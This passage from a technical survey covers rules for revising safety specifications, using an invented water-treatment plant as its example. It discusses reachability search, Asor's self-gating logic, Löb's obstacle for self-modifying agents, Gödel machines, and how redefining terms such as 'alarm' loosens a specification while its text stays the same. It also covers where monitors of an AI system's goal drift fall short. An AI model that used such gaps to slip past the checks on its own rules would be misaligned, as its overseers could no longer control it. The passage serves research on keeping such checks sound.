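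The search can be fast. Jha and colleagues built a case with 16 roles and 40 rules in which an unsafe state was at least 22 changes away. They first discarded rules that could not affect the answer, which cut the number of reachable states from about 2.7 million to 6,000. NuSMV, a program that checks whether a property holds in every reachable state, then found the unsafe state in 0.13 seconds. It also returns the sequence of changes that leads to that state. When rules were discarded first, all five randomly generated cases finished within 73 seconds, although four of them had not finished within 30 minutes otherwise. These were small or artificial cases, so they don't show how well the method works on a large organisation's real rules.

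Other methods search backwards from the unwanted outcome. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) describes one that covers any number of users and roles.

### From permissions to specifications

All this research concerns permissions. Applying it to versions of a safety specification is an extrapolation, and the water plant examples below are invented to show how that could work.

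Lanotte comes closest to making the connection. In that framework, the designer fixes the set of permitted revisions before the system starts, and the theorem about the protected core and envelope holds for every finite chain of them, so it covers all reachable versions by proof instead of search. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies reachability to AI agents, defining an agent's policy as unsafe if it requests a forbidden tool at any point it can reach. But this concerns what one agent may do in a run, not how the rules governing it may change.

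### Searching a small graph

Suppose a version of the water plant's specification has three settings: a concentration limit of 4.0 or 4.1 mg/L, a shutdown deadline of 10 or 8 seconds, and an alarm that needs one sensor or two. The designers consider 4.1 mg/L unsafe in combination with a two-sensor alarm. They write three rules:

- **Limit rule.** Operators may raise the limit to 4.1 mg/L while one sensor is enough for an alarm.
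- **Deadline rule.** Operators may shorten the deadline to 8 seconds at any time.
- **Alarm rule.** Operators may require two sensors once the deadline is 8 seconds, since a faster shutdown makes up for a later alarm.

Each version is a point in a graph, and each permitted revision is an arrow from one point to another. The search works as follows:

1. Start a list that contains only the baseline.
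2. For each new version on the list, work out every version that one permitted revision could produce. Add those not already listed, and note which version each came from.
3. If any of them is unsafe, follow the notes back to the baseline and report the path.
4. If a round adds nothing, stop. No permitted sequence reaches an unsafe version.

The search always ends because the set of versions is finite and each joins the list only once.

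| Revisions from the baseline | New versions found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 mg/L, 10 s, one sensor |
| 1 | 4.1 mg/L, 10 s, one sensor; 4.0 mg/L, 8 s, one sensor |
| 2 | 4.1 mg/L, 8 s, one sensor; 4.0 mg/L, 8 s, two sensors |
| 3 | **4.1 mg/L, 8 s, two sensors (unsafe)** |

The plant can reach the unsafe version by raising the limit, shortening the deadline and then changing the alarm (proposals 1, 2 and 4). Each step satisfies its rule, and the alarm rule allows the last one because it doesn't check the limit. The limit rule does check the number of sensors, so it would have prevented this combination if the alarm had changed first.

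### Versions with no route to a repair

The obvious correction is to let operators require two sensors only while the limit is 4.0 mg/L. A second search then finds five reachable versions, all safe.

But the corrected rules have the opposite defect. Suppose the sensors age and false alarms start shutting down the plant several times a day, so the operators need a two-sensor alarm. If they have already raised the limit, they can't adopt one, because the alarm rule now requires a limit of 4.0 and no rule allows them to lower the limit. The specification has reached a dead end, a version from which no sequence of permitted revisions leads to the repair it needs.

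The same graph reveals dead ends if the search runs backwards:

1. Mark every safe version that contains the repair. Here there is only one, with 4.0 mg/L, 8 seconds and two sensors.
2. Mark every version from which one permitted revision leads to a marked version, and repeat until nothing new is marked.
3. Report every reachable version without a mark.

The search marks the baseline and the version with the shorter deadline, and reports both versions with a limit of 4.1. The designers can then add a rule that lets operators lower the limit at any time. When they repeat both searches, they find that the repair is now available from every reachable version and that the unsafe combination still cannot be reached.

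In Li and colleagues' terms, the search checks whether each repair that the designers have listed is possible from every reachable version. Under the final rules, operators who adopt the two-sensor alarm can never return to one sensor, but the search doesn't report this unless the designers list that change as a possible repair.

Lanotte advises against protecting too much of a response, which helps avoid dead ends of this kind, but his paper doesn't search for them. If a repair requires loosening the specification, a tightening-only rule creates a dead end at the baseline, though the protection may still justify the rule.

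The search is still useful even if designers can list the unsafe versions and have the gate reject them directly. In the example, rejecting 4.1 mg/L with two sensors leaves the operators with no allowed way to make the repair, as the corrected alarm rule does. The gate checks only the current proposal, so it can't detect that a revision will make a later repair impossible.

### Numeric limits

If a limit can take any value, there are infinitely many versions and no search can list them all. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) reports that the corresponding question for roles with parameters is undecidable if the parameters can take infinitely many values. Rounding every limit to 0.1 mg/L and setting a maximum makes the graph finite, but it can still be huge, since ten settings with twenty values each give about ten trillion versions.

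For many numeric rules, a short proof can replace the search. To show that the limit never exceeds a ceiling *M*, it is enough to establish two things:

1. The baseline's limit is at most *M*.
2. If a version's limit is at most *M*, every permitted revision of it also has a limit of at most *M*.

An envelope that caps the limit at 4.1 mg/L passes for *M* = 4.1, because it restricts the new limit regardless of the old one. A solver can check this with a single query before the plant starts operating.

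The rule that allows increases of up to 2.5% per revision fails the second test for every positive *M*, because a version at *M* may move to 1.025*M*. Failing this test doesn't always mean that an unsafe version is reachable, since the version at *M* might be out of reach. Under this rule an unsafe version is reachable, because the increases compound and eventually pass any ceiling. The designers can learn this before anyone proposes a revision.

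Under other rules, the second test can give a false alarm. Suppose every change must be exactly 0.1 mg/L, and operators may raise the limit only if it is below 4.05. Starting from 4.0, they can never exceed 4.1. But the second test fails for *M* = 4.1 because a version at 4.04 could move to 4.14, even though no sequence of revisions produces 4.04. Adding "and the limit is a multiple of 0.1" to the claim removes the false alarm.

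If a rule depends on history, each point in the graph has to include what the gate remembers as well as the version. For the spacing rule, these are the two stored bits that record recent raises. Setting a ceiling of 4.2 mg/L gives these results for the rules discussed so far:

| Revision rule | Highest limit that any permitted sequence can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Increase of at most 2.5% per revision | None | Fails |
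| Tightening only | 4.0 mg/L | Passes |
| Total increase of at most 5% over the baseline | 4.2 mg/L | Passes |
| Envelope capped at 4.1 mg/L | 4.1 mg/L | Passes |
| No raise within two revisions of another | None | Fails |
| At most two raises of 0.1 mg/L ever | 4.2 mg/L | Passes |

The results of statistical tests can't be computed in advance, because they depend on data that doesn't exist yet. A cautious analysis therefore assumes that any revision might pass its test and relies only on the structural limits to prevent drift. The chance of wrongly accepting a revision still counts against the error budget.

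These results do not cover the redefinition of "alarm" in the fourth proposal. The small graph could represent this change only because the number of sensors was one of the version's settings. If that number appears only in the world model, the old and new versions are the same point in the graph, so a search can visit every point without finding the change.

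## Specifications that accept or reject their own updates

An advance search for unsafe versions of a specification is valid only while the revision rules stay the same. In the designs described so far, those rules are kept outside the specification, in a solver query, a monitoring program or a blockchain script. Someone who edits the rules there can change which revisions are accepted without changing the specification.

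If one language could express the specification, the proposed updates and the rule for accepting or rejecting them, that rule could be a requirement in the specification. The system would receive updates as inputs, like sensor readings, and the verifier could check the system's response to every possible update. A single language would also remove the need to translate policies into the solver's logic, a step that can introduce mistakes.

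A specification that accepts or rejects its own updates has to refer to sentences of its own language, and a language that can do this freely can express paradoxes.

### Tarski's limit

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Roughly, a language is rich enough if it includes arithmetic, because logicians can then number its sentences and describe operations on text, such as substituting one phrase for another, as calculations on those numbers.

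Suppose the language had a formula True(*x*) that held for exactly the numbers of true sentences. Three steps lead to a contradiction:

1. Use substitution to construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "not True(the number of *L*)".
2. If *L* is true, then True holds for its number, so *L* is false.
3. If *L* is false, then True fails for its number, so *L* is true.

The usual solution is to define truth in a second, stronger language. A rule in the stronger language can evaluate updates in the weaker one, but evaluating changes to that rule requires a still stronger language.

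### Sentences without their text

Asor (2024), in *Guarded Successor*, avoids the paradox by giving up something it depends on. The first step above needs access to the text of a sentence, and Asor's language has none:

1. A sentence can appear inside another sentence, in curly brackets, but only as a complete value. No operation can read its symbols or substitute anything into it.
2. Logically equivalent sentences count as the same value, however differently people wrote them.
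3. The operations "and", "or" and "not" combine values into new ones. Together they form a Boolean algebra, in which 0 is the value of every contradiction and 1 the value of every sentence that holds in all circumstances.
4. A formula can test whether a value equals 0, and it can quantify over values, as in "there is a sentence *x* such that…".

A revision rule can do most of its checks by testing whether a specification equals 0. One specification implies another exactly when (first and not second) = 0, so this test detects tightenings, equivalent rewordings and contradictions.

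The algebra must also be atomless, which means that below every nonzero value there is a smaller nonzero one. This means any consistent specification can be tightened without becoming a contradiction. Any logic with infinitely many symbols has this property, because each sentence uses only finitely many of them. Adding "and *p*", where *p* is an unused symbol, makes the sentence strictly stronger.

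Asor uses these properties to remove quantifiers. Suppose the water plant's designers want to know whether any specification *x* could keep every action in *L* available and allow nothing outside *S*:

there is an *x* such that (*L* and not *x*) = 0 and (*x* and not *S*) = 0

The answer is yes exactly when (*L* and not *S*) = 0, which no longer contains *x*. George Boole discovered this method for equations. It extends to conditions with "≠ 0" because the algebra is atomless, meaning that any nonzero element can be split into smaller nonzero ones. When several such conditions each require some behaviour to remain allowed, there is therefore always enough to divide among them. Once the quantifiers are gone, a program only has to work out whether particular values are 0.

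Asor calls the resulting language NSO, for "nullary second order". A program can decide every NSO sentence if it can decide the language that supplies the sentences in brackets. That language can be NSO itself, with brackets nested to any finite depth, and the program works outwards from the innermost. A sentence in brackets is always shorter than the one around it, so no sentence can quote itself.

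### Adding time, inputs and outputs

NSO has no notion of time. Guarded Successor, Asor's temporal logic, adds it. A specification in this language is a formula about the inputs and outputs at the current step and at a fixed number of earlier steps, and the formula must hold at every step. For every input there must be a suitable output, chosen without knowledge of later inputs:

for every *x*₁ there is a *y*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is a *y*₂ such that…

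This is stricter than asking whether some run satisfies the formula. Suppose a specification requires each chlorine dose to equal the demand at the next step. Many runs satisfy it, but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller would have to know the demand in advance.

The decision procedure finds such problems by looking further and further ahead:

1. Start with the specification φ and call it φ₁.
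2. Let φₙ₊₁ mean that φ holds now and that, for every next input, there is a next output for which φₙ holds.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formula stops changing.

The formulas can only become stricter. With a fixed set of variables and constants, an atomless algebra has only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning, so the process must stop. For the dosing rule, φ₂ requires the current dose to equal every possible demand at once. No dose can, so the procedure reports that no controller exists.

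If the final formula holds at each step, the system can always continue. A solver can run the formula as a program by inserting the inputs and earlier values at each step and solving for the outputs. Comparing the final formulas of two specifications shows whether every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

The values in Guarded Successor can be sentences of Guarded Successor, so an input can be a proposed specification. In ordinary temporal formulas over versions, "loosening" is a basic statement that a separate solver has to evaluate, whereas in Guarded Successor the comparison can be written in the formula itself.

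### A gate for the chlorine limit

According to Asor, the language makes it possible for the first time to "reject a software update if it doesn't satisfy certain desired properties" when the program, the update and the properties are all in the same language. He doesn't write out such a rule, but one for the water plant could look like this. Let *u*ₙ be the update proposed at step *n*, *s*ₙ the version in force, and *D* the desired property:

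- if *u*ₙ ≠ 0 and (*u*ₙ and not *D*) = 0, then *s*ₙ = *u*ₙ
- otherwise, *s*ₙ = *s*ₙ₋₁

The second condition admits only updates that imply *D*. The first excludes updates that no program can satisfy, such as the dosing rule that requires foresight. Without the first condition, a contradiction would be accepted, as it would under a rule that allows only tightening.

Suppose *D* requires that the concentration never exceeds 4.2 mg/L and that the pump stops within 10 seconds of every alarm, and suppose the language in the brackets can express such limits.

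| Proposal | Is there a run that the update allows and *D* forbids? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit up to 4.1 | No | Accepted |
| 2. Shutdown in 8 s | No | Accepted |
| 3. Limit up to 4.2 | No | Accepted |
| 4. "Alarm" means two sensors | No, the value is the same as before | Accepted |
| 5. Limit up to 4.3 | Yes, for example one that reaches 4.25 | Refused |

Other rules need only small edits. Replacing *D* with *s*ₙ₋₁ gives the tightening-only rule, and adding (*L* and not *u*ₙ) = 0 keeps the actions in *L* available.

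Asor's other example is a robot that must check whether a user's command is consistent with its safety conditions. Consistency is a weaker test than implication. A limit of 4.3 mg/L is consistent with a cap of 4.2, since a run that stays below 4.2 satisfies both. Consistency is enough if the system adds the command to its existing conditions, but not if an update replaces them.

### What the abstraction gives up

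Decidability means that a program will eventually answer every question about an update, a guarantee that Harrison and colleagues showed does not exist for the corresponding question about permissions. But the program may take a long time. Asor's upper limit on the number of different formulas with *n* variables and *k* constants is 2^(2^(*k*·2ⁿ)). A specification with one input, one output and a memory of one step has four variables, so with a single constant the limit is 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The procedure may finish after a few rounds, as it does for the dosing rule, but a slow answer would leave the gate in the same position as a solver that can't finish.

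Treating equivalent formulas as the same value also rules out any rule that depends on how a specification is written. For example, Lanotte's framework lets a revision replace only one of two adaptive parts, a restriction that has no meaning if the text is discarded. A rule also cannot distinguish a one-page specification from an equivalent one of a thousand pages, though only the first is easy for people to review.

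The algebra orders specifications but does not measure the distance between them. It can represent that one specification is looser than another, but not that it is 2.5% looser or that a specification allows a dangerous run with a probability of one in a million. Numerical budgets would need a different mechanism.

The gate can check only updates that are sentences of the language. The solver that evaluates those sentences is ordinary software, so the gate can't check changes to it, and a faulty new version could accept anything.

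### The Tau language

Asor's company, IDNI, is implementing these ideas in a language called Tau. In April 2025, IDNI's *tau-lang* repository included builds for Linux and Windows, an interactive prompt, and a syntax for Boolean functions, formulas and complete specifications. Tau Net (2024), the related blockchain project, reported that a developer had started writing its blockchain in Tau.

The application closest to AI safety is IDNI's *Formal policy-semantics cage for HTTP 402 agentic payments (x402 + MPP)*, a package for controlling what AI agents spend online. According to its description, people keep spending rules in data files and scripts, where nobody can prove that two rules don't contradict each other.

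It is less clear how much of the theory runs in practice. *Safe infinite-recursive tables in Tau Language*, a tutorial from May 2026, covers tables that users can revise one region at a time. Most of that table language could not yet run, and the working fragment leaves out full NSO and full Guarded Successor. The author deliberately limited the fragment to what they had proved, so the omission doesn't establish that the main Tau program lacks these features.

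Asor's work also appears to have had limited outside scrutiny. He thanks three people for reviewing the material, and his proofs fill only a few pages. He leaves out the method for finding outputs that satisfy a formula, which is needed to run a specification. Machine-checked proof found mistakes even in Cedar's much narrower comparison.

Patents may have discouraged independent implementations. The 2024 paper's terms allow free use of the methods for personal, educational and academic purposes, but not for creating open-source software for distribution to others. Those terms would have stopped outsiders from publishing a second implementation to compare with IDNI's. The payments package has more generous terms: it has an open-source licence and includes a free patent grant for open-source software that meets its conditions. Companies need a commercial licence to host the package themselves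 or build it into closed products. The package's terms don't necessarily extend to the rest of Tau.

### Who may change the rule

The gate for the chlorine limit works only if no update can remove it. If updates replace just the dosing requirements, the gate stays in place. If an update can replace the whole program, a successor might obey *D* and accept every later update without checking it. The designers could require the successor to have a gate too:

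- *D*₀: the concentration never exceeds 4.2 mg/L.
- *D*₁: *D*₀ holds, and the system accepts only updates that imply *D*₀.
- *D*₂: *D*₀ holds, and the system accepts only updates that imply *D*₁.

Each level protects one more generation. No sentence can quote itself, so the series ends at the last level the designers write. They could cover every generation by giving the gate the whole current program as an input and requiring each update to imply that program, but then no update could loosen the gate or the dosing rules.

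The same regress affects any meta-specification. People may need to revise it, and the rule for revising it may need revising in turn. The regress can stop in three places.

One is a top level that nothing inside the system can change. Lanotte's core and governor work this way, and Sengupta similarly keeps the language model frozen and the error budget fixed. The proofs that a core or envelope survives any number of revisions depend on a fixed top level. But mistakes at the top last as long as the system does. For example, the property *D* above sets no minimum concentration, and no update could add one.

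A rule can also govern its own amendment, as Cardano's constitution does by setting the vote needed to replace it. Every part can then be repaired, but the easiest way to repeal the rule limits how much protection it gives. A search for unsafe versions would have to track each version together with the rule in force at the time. This could reveal two-step plans like the one in Artikis's example run.

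The remaining option is to leave the last decision to people outside the formal system, such as a regulator or a review board. They can respond to reasons that no formula covers, including evidence that *D* is wrong. But no theorem limits what they decide, and a persuasive proposer can sway them. The first option often becomes this one in practice, because somebody can usually shut down a system with a fixed top level and install another.

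### Löb's theorem

A rule that governs its own amendment faces a further obstacle when it replaces the proof checker. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if a theory *T* includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* proves φ. If such a theory is consistent, it can't prove that all its own theorems are true, because it would then prove the statement for φ = "0 = 1" and, by Löb's theorem, prove that 0 = 1.

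Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored what this means for self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor built on the same principles, which can approve another, and so on. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it finds a proof in *T* that *b* is safe.
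2. The agent can't know in advance which actions the successor will consider, so it needs a general argument that they will be safe.
3. That argument requires the step "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe", for every *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this for a given *b* only if it already proves that *b* is safe.

The agent must therefore either work out all its successor's decisions beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building it, or refuse to build it.

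An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₅ can trust a successor that uses *T*₄. Like the nested gates, this series ends. After five generations, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve any successor by this method.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep each generation's theory from being weaker than the last. One uses a number κ whose value the theory leaves open. Each agent trusts its successor's conclusions for a horizon one step shorter than its own, and because κ has no fixed value, every generation can use the same theory. But the guarantee holds only up to κ, and they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

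Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its evidence.

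Most revisions of a specification don't run into Löb's theorem. A gate that checks whether each update implies *D* looks at one update at a time and never needs to prove that its own logic is sound. Even replacing the proof checker can be manageable if the new one accepts only theorems that the old one could prove. The old logic may well be able to prove that this condition holds, because it is a statement about two programs and doesn't depend on whether the theorems are true. People who trust the old checker then have as much reason to trust the new one, but this rule only allows tightening, so the new checker can't prove anything more.

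### How a Gödel machine changes its own proof checker

The Gödel machine, in contrast, has no permanent gate. In Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, the initial program has two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, what the designers know about the environment, the program itself and the utility function it should maximise. The machine works as follows:

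1. The proof searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them.
2. A checking instruction tests whether the latest proof ends in a target theorem, which states that running the candidate now has higher utility than leaving the current program as it is.
3. If so, and there is still time, the machine runs the candidate, which can rewrite any of the software, including the searcher and the checking instruction.

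The machine must prove the same theorem to change its checker as to make any other change. Schmidhuber argues that this collapses all the meta-levels into one. The utility in the theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, including any later rewrites the new checker would approve, so a rewrite that allowed destructive ones should fail the test. "Leaving the program as it is" includes the option of searching for something better. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it adopts is at least as good as waiting for another.

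The machine may replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them. It may also change its utility function, but only if the old function rates the change as an improvement. The old function evaluates everything that follows from the change, whereas comparing neighbouring versions covers only the next version. In the water plant, a machine whose utility function penalised concentrations above 4.2 mg/L would have no reason to drop the penalty just so that a later version could exceed the limit.

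Löb's theorem limits how many such rewrites the machine can justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He suggests that a proof might be easy because the machine only has to show that the change is worth the brief time it takes, without calculating the utility of either making it or not. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is generally good, and showing that seems to require a kind of trust in its own axioms that the machine can't prove is justified. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine would need to prove something similar from those axioms.

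Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and argues that people couldn't do much in such cases either. That is debatable, because people regularly rely on a logic whose consistency they can't prove within it. He also suggests that a realistic machine should attach probabilities to its theorems, since all hardware makes errors, and that this avoids some consistency problems.

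Schmidhuber's 2006 survey, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, reported that the Gödel machine had no practical implementation and that one would probably need carefully chosen axioms. The Statistical Gödel Machine can run on real tasks because it replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

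## When the formula stays the same and its meaning changes

All the rules described so far, including those a specification applies to its own updates, compare formulas, but the terms in a formula are defined outside it. In the water plant's shutdown requirement, the world model defines "alarm", and that model depends on sensors and on the software that interprets their readings. A sceptic can therefore accept every theorem about revision rules and still object that the rules protect a specification's wording but not its meaning.

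### The shutdowns that proposal 4 removes

Proposal 4, which redefines "alarm" so that two sensors must trip instead of one, is the sceptic's best example. If the operators have accepted the earlier proposals, the pump must stop within 8 seconds of every alarm. The twelve sensors have 4,096 possible combinations of tripped and untripped. The old definition counts 4,095 of them as alarms, and the new one excludes the 12 in which exactly one sensor has tripped. Those 12 are only 0.3% of the combinations, but every alarm begins with one of them unless two sensors trip at the same instant.

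| Event | Latest shutdown, old definition | Latest shutdown, new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors trip at the same instant | After 8 s | After 8 s |
| A second sensor trips 20 minutes after the first, which is still tripped | After 8 s | After 20 min 8 s |
| One sensor trips and clears before another trips | After 8 s | Never |
| Eleven sensors have failed and the twelfth trips | After 8 s | Never |

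None of the rules so far blocks the proposal because of these effects, though some count it as a change if the number of sensors is one of the specification's settings.

Let φ be the text of a specification, *M* the world model, and *S*(φ, *M*) the set of runs that φ allows when *M* supplies the definitions. Proposal 4 keeps φ and replaces *M* with *M′*, so the question is whether

*S*(φ, *M′*) ⊆ *S*(φ, *M*)

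The set on the left is not contained in the set on the right, because a run in which one sensor trips and the pump keeps going belongs only to the left set. Comparing sets of runs instead of texts reveals this only if the runs are recorded as sensor readings. A record that lists only the times of alarms doesn't show the difference, because it already depends on the definition of "alarm".

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They consider a monitor that reads only an AI system's internal record, meaning its inputs, states, outputs and logs. If two runs leave the same record but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, the monitor gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Similarly, a gate that reads only the text of a specification gets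 the same input from proposal 4 as from a proposal to change nothing, so it needs information from outside the text to detect drift in meaning.

### Three ways a meaning can change

The most direct way to change a formula's meaning without editing it is to redefine one of its terms. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which this would be easy. The design adds a predicate to temporal logic that is true whenever an agent is dealing with an instance of a particular concept. Its value comes from an ontology, a structured list of a field's concepts and their instances. If a rule restricts what an agent may do with confidential records, deleting one record type from the ontology could lift the restriction for that type without changing any formula.

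A new world model can also merge cases that the old one kept apart. Suppose the old model tracks the chlorine concentration at each of the twelve sensors, and the baseline's limit of 4.0 mg/L applies to them all. To speed up verification, a new model assumes that the water is perfectly mixed and tracks only the average. A run with 4.6 mg/L at one sensor and 3.9 mg/L at the others breaks the limit in the old model. In the new one, the average is 3.96 mg/L, so the run is acceptable.

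Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract world model can make verification easier while reducing accuracy. One safeguard they describe is a proof that the model is a sound abstraction, meaning roughly that it covers everything the real system might do next. The proof supports the model's predictions but doesn't ensure that its terms keep their meaning. A model that tracks only an average could cover every way that average might change and still classify a local excess as acceptable. To prevent that, the model must treat a simplified state as within the limit only if every real state it represents is too.

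The remaining way to change a formula's meaning is to change the parser, the software that converts events into formal terms. In Lanotte's framework, events reach the monitor already labelled with terms from a fixed list, and the protected core uses those labels. If an update makes the labelling software stop marking some low-oxygen alerts as critical, the core stays the same but applies to fewer patients. VEPA, the guardrail for AI agents, uses a language model for this conversion. At the water plant, new sensor firmware might report a sensor as tripped only after its reading has been high for 30 seconds. Every shutdown would then happen up to 30 seconds later, and shorter spikes would not cause one, even though the specification and the definition of "alarm" had not changed.

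*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports similar problems in an analytics platform with several AI agents. Nothing ensured that the agents used the same version of the platform's definitions. They could also refer to one machining area by three different names, only one of which matched the definitions.

### How meaning drifted in the Isabelle project

In the water tank project that Woodcock and colleagues examined, meanings changed even though Isabelle checked the files containing every definition. The edit that made a full tank count as safe removed the margin the outline had left for a disturbance or a measurement error. Six of the sixteen changed declarations, including the safety requirement itself and the overflow monitor, concerned the capacity limit or the range of times the requirement covered. The new definitions and theorems were consistent with one another, so no proof failed.

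Other changes came from defining three terms that the outline had left open, which stood for the tanks' differential equations, the measurement of durations, and a valid run of the whole system. Each definition committed the project to one interpretation. The definition of a valid run accepted any collection of observations as long as the system could reach each one, even if no single run could contain them all. Woodcock and colleagues warn that a definition like this can make a theorem easy to prove by including what the theorem is supposed to show.

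The team's audit worked as follows:

1. A program listed the 100 named declarations in the outline and matched them with the later version. It listed the 295 names added since then separately.
2. The researchers inspected every match that was not identical, and every case where someone had renamed, split or merged a declaration.
3. They classified each change and recorded their reasons.

The later version completed nine of the ten proofs that the outline left unfinished, three of them only after rewording the statements. The main theorem was still unproved in its original form.

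A declaration counted as identical if its own statement or definition had not changed. A theorem could therefore count as identical even if a definition it relied on had changed, so the 84 identical declarations may include some whose meaning changed.

The team then fixed four architectural invariants, rules that every later version had to obey:

- If the project restates the model in another logic, the restatement must preserve the original meaning.
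- A result carried from one logic to another must depend on a proof that the translation preserves truth.
- Each of the four safety and performance requirements must be traceable from its original form to its translated one.
- A public claim that all the requirements hold must reveal any premises that remain unproved.

They also rebuilt the project under contracts, machine-readable lists of the parts of the files that each task could change. The checker that enforced these contracts could not check whether an authorised new definition had the right meaning, so the developers still had to decide that. If a proof was impossible within its contract, they had to write a wider contract that named the additional change.

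The rebuilt version completed all ten proofs within the original nine files. The main theorem no longer assumes any of the four requirements directly, but it still assumes that the run meets a list of detailed conditions, including one for strict safety. Nobody has proved that real runs of the modelled plant and controller meet those conditions, and the team recorded this as a separate unfinished task. A co-author repeated the final checks, but no outside group has done so.

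### Whether harm can be specified at all

Unlike the tank project's specification, a safety specification for advanced AI may need terms such as "harm" that have no accepted formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and that a robust rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would require a very detailed world model. One approach they list combines a top-level logical formula with neural networks that learn which physical states match certain human concepts. Retraining such a network could change what counts as harm without changing the formula, much as proposal 4 changes what counts as an alarm.

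Critics doubt that such definitions can ever be good enough. One of the paper's co-authors collects their objections in a post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic argues that proofs will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and expects no provable safety for DNA synthesis machines, drones or chatbots. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

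The post replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as its errors are on the cautious side. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it can't predict the exact temperature. The post applies this to viruses. Predicting precisely how a virus affects a person might require simulating the whole body, but ruling out infection requires only showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

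The post also replies that a specification can be narrow, ruling out certain states in one setting instead of defining safety in general. It adds that a monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a more conservative controller if they diverge.

The post concedes that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. One commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another said it was "risible" to think useful models of this kind were feasible, and argued that anyone with a real guarantee would not need a monitor. The argument about monitors is weak, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model is right. The question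 about psychology is harder to answer, and the post's concessions suggest that its co-author would not rely on the approach there.

The replies are most convincing for infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, where scientists understand the processes well. But proposal 4 succeeds in a water plant, and the post's safeguards would not catch it. A world model that requires two sensors for an alarm predicts the sensor readings just as accurately as one that requires a single sensor, so the change would not make the observations diverge from the predictions. A formula's meaning can therefore change even where the relevant terms are easy to define.

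### Putting definitions under the revision rules

The post also recommends version control for both world models and specifications, which records each change but does not determine whether it is acceptable. A gate can determine that if it versions the specification and its definitions together and substitutes the definitions into the formula before comparing versions. After substitution, Proposal 4 changes "at least one sensor has tripped" to "at least two" in the shutdown requirement, and a solver identifies the change as a loosening.

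Operators need to be able to correct errors in the world model, so the same rule should not apply to all of it. The definitions determine what the specification allows (*S*), while the equations for mixing and sensor response determine what the system can do (*B*). A change to the equations should require a new proof of *B* ⊆ *S* and a check against data. Without the data check, a false equation could let an unsafe controller pass verification. For example, if the equations wrongly implied that a second sensor always trips within one second of the first, a controller that waited for two sensors could pass under the old definition.

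A change to a definition must also invalidate old proofs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) studies when an AI system may rely on a message, including cases where an agent keeps relying on a successful check after an edit has invalidated the evidence for it. In the paper's framework, a sound guard accepts an observation only if every possible world that matches it passes the checks. A gate built this way could not accept the shutdown requirement from its text alone, because the text matches worlds in which an alarm needs two sensors.

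This defence does not cover the parser. Even after the definitions are substituted, the formula still refers to tripped sensors, and the firmware determines what counts as tripped.

### Freezing the vocabulary

A simpler rule forbids redefining an existing term. Operators who want an alarm that needs two sensors must introduce a new term, such as "double alarm", and edit the shutdown requirement to use it. Proposal 4 therefore fails as written. The new version changes the requirement's text, so the ordinary revision rules apply to it.

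However, the meaning of a frozen term can still change in use. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes certifying a core vocabulary for AI agents, but warns that model updates or new contexts can invalidate a certified term. It therefore suggests periodically asking the agents for verdicts on recent events and recalculating a bound on how often they disagree about each term. This catches a change in one agent's usage, but not a change that all the agents share. If all the plant's software adopted the two-sensor alarm at once, its verdicts would still agree.

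A frozen definition can also become obsolete. If the plant replaced its twelve sensors with one optical scanner, "any one of the twelve sensors trips" would never be true again, and the shutdown requirement would never apply.

### Translating old sentences into new terms

When the vocabulary has to change, a gate can require a translation that preserves the truth of old sentences. Institution theory, Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall's general account of logical systems, includes a suitable condition, called the satisfaction condition. Let σ be the translation from the old vocabulary to the new, *m* a run described in the new vocabulary, and *m*|σ the same run read back in the old one. For every sentence φ in the old vocabulary,

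*m* satisfies σ(φ) if and only if *m*|σ satisfies φ

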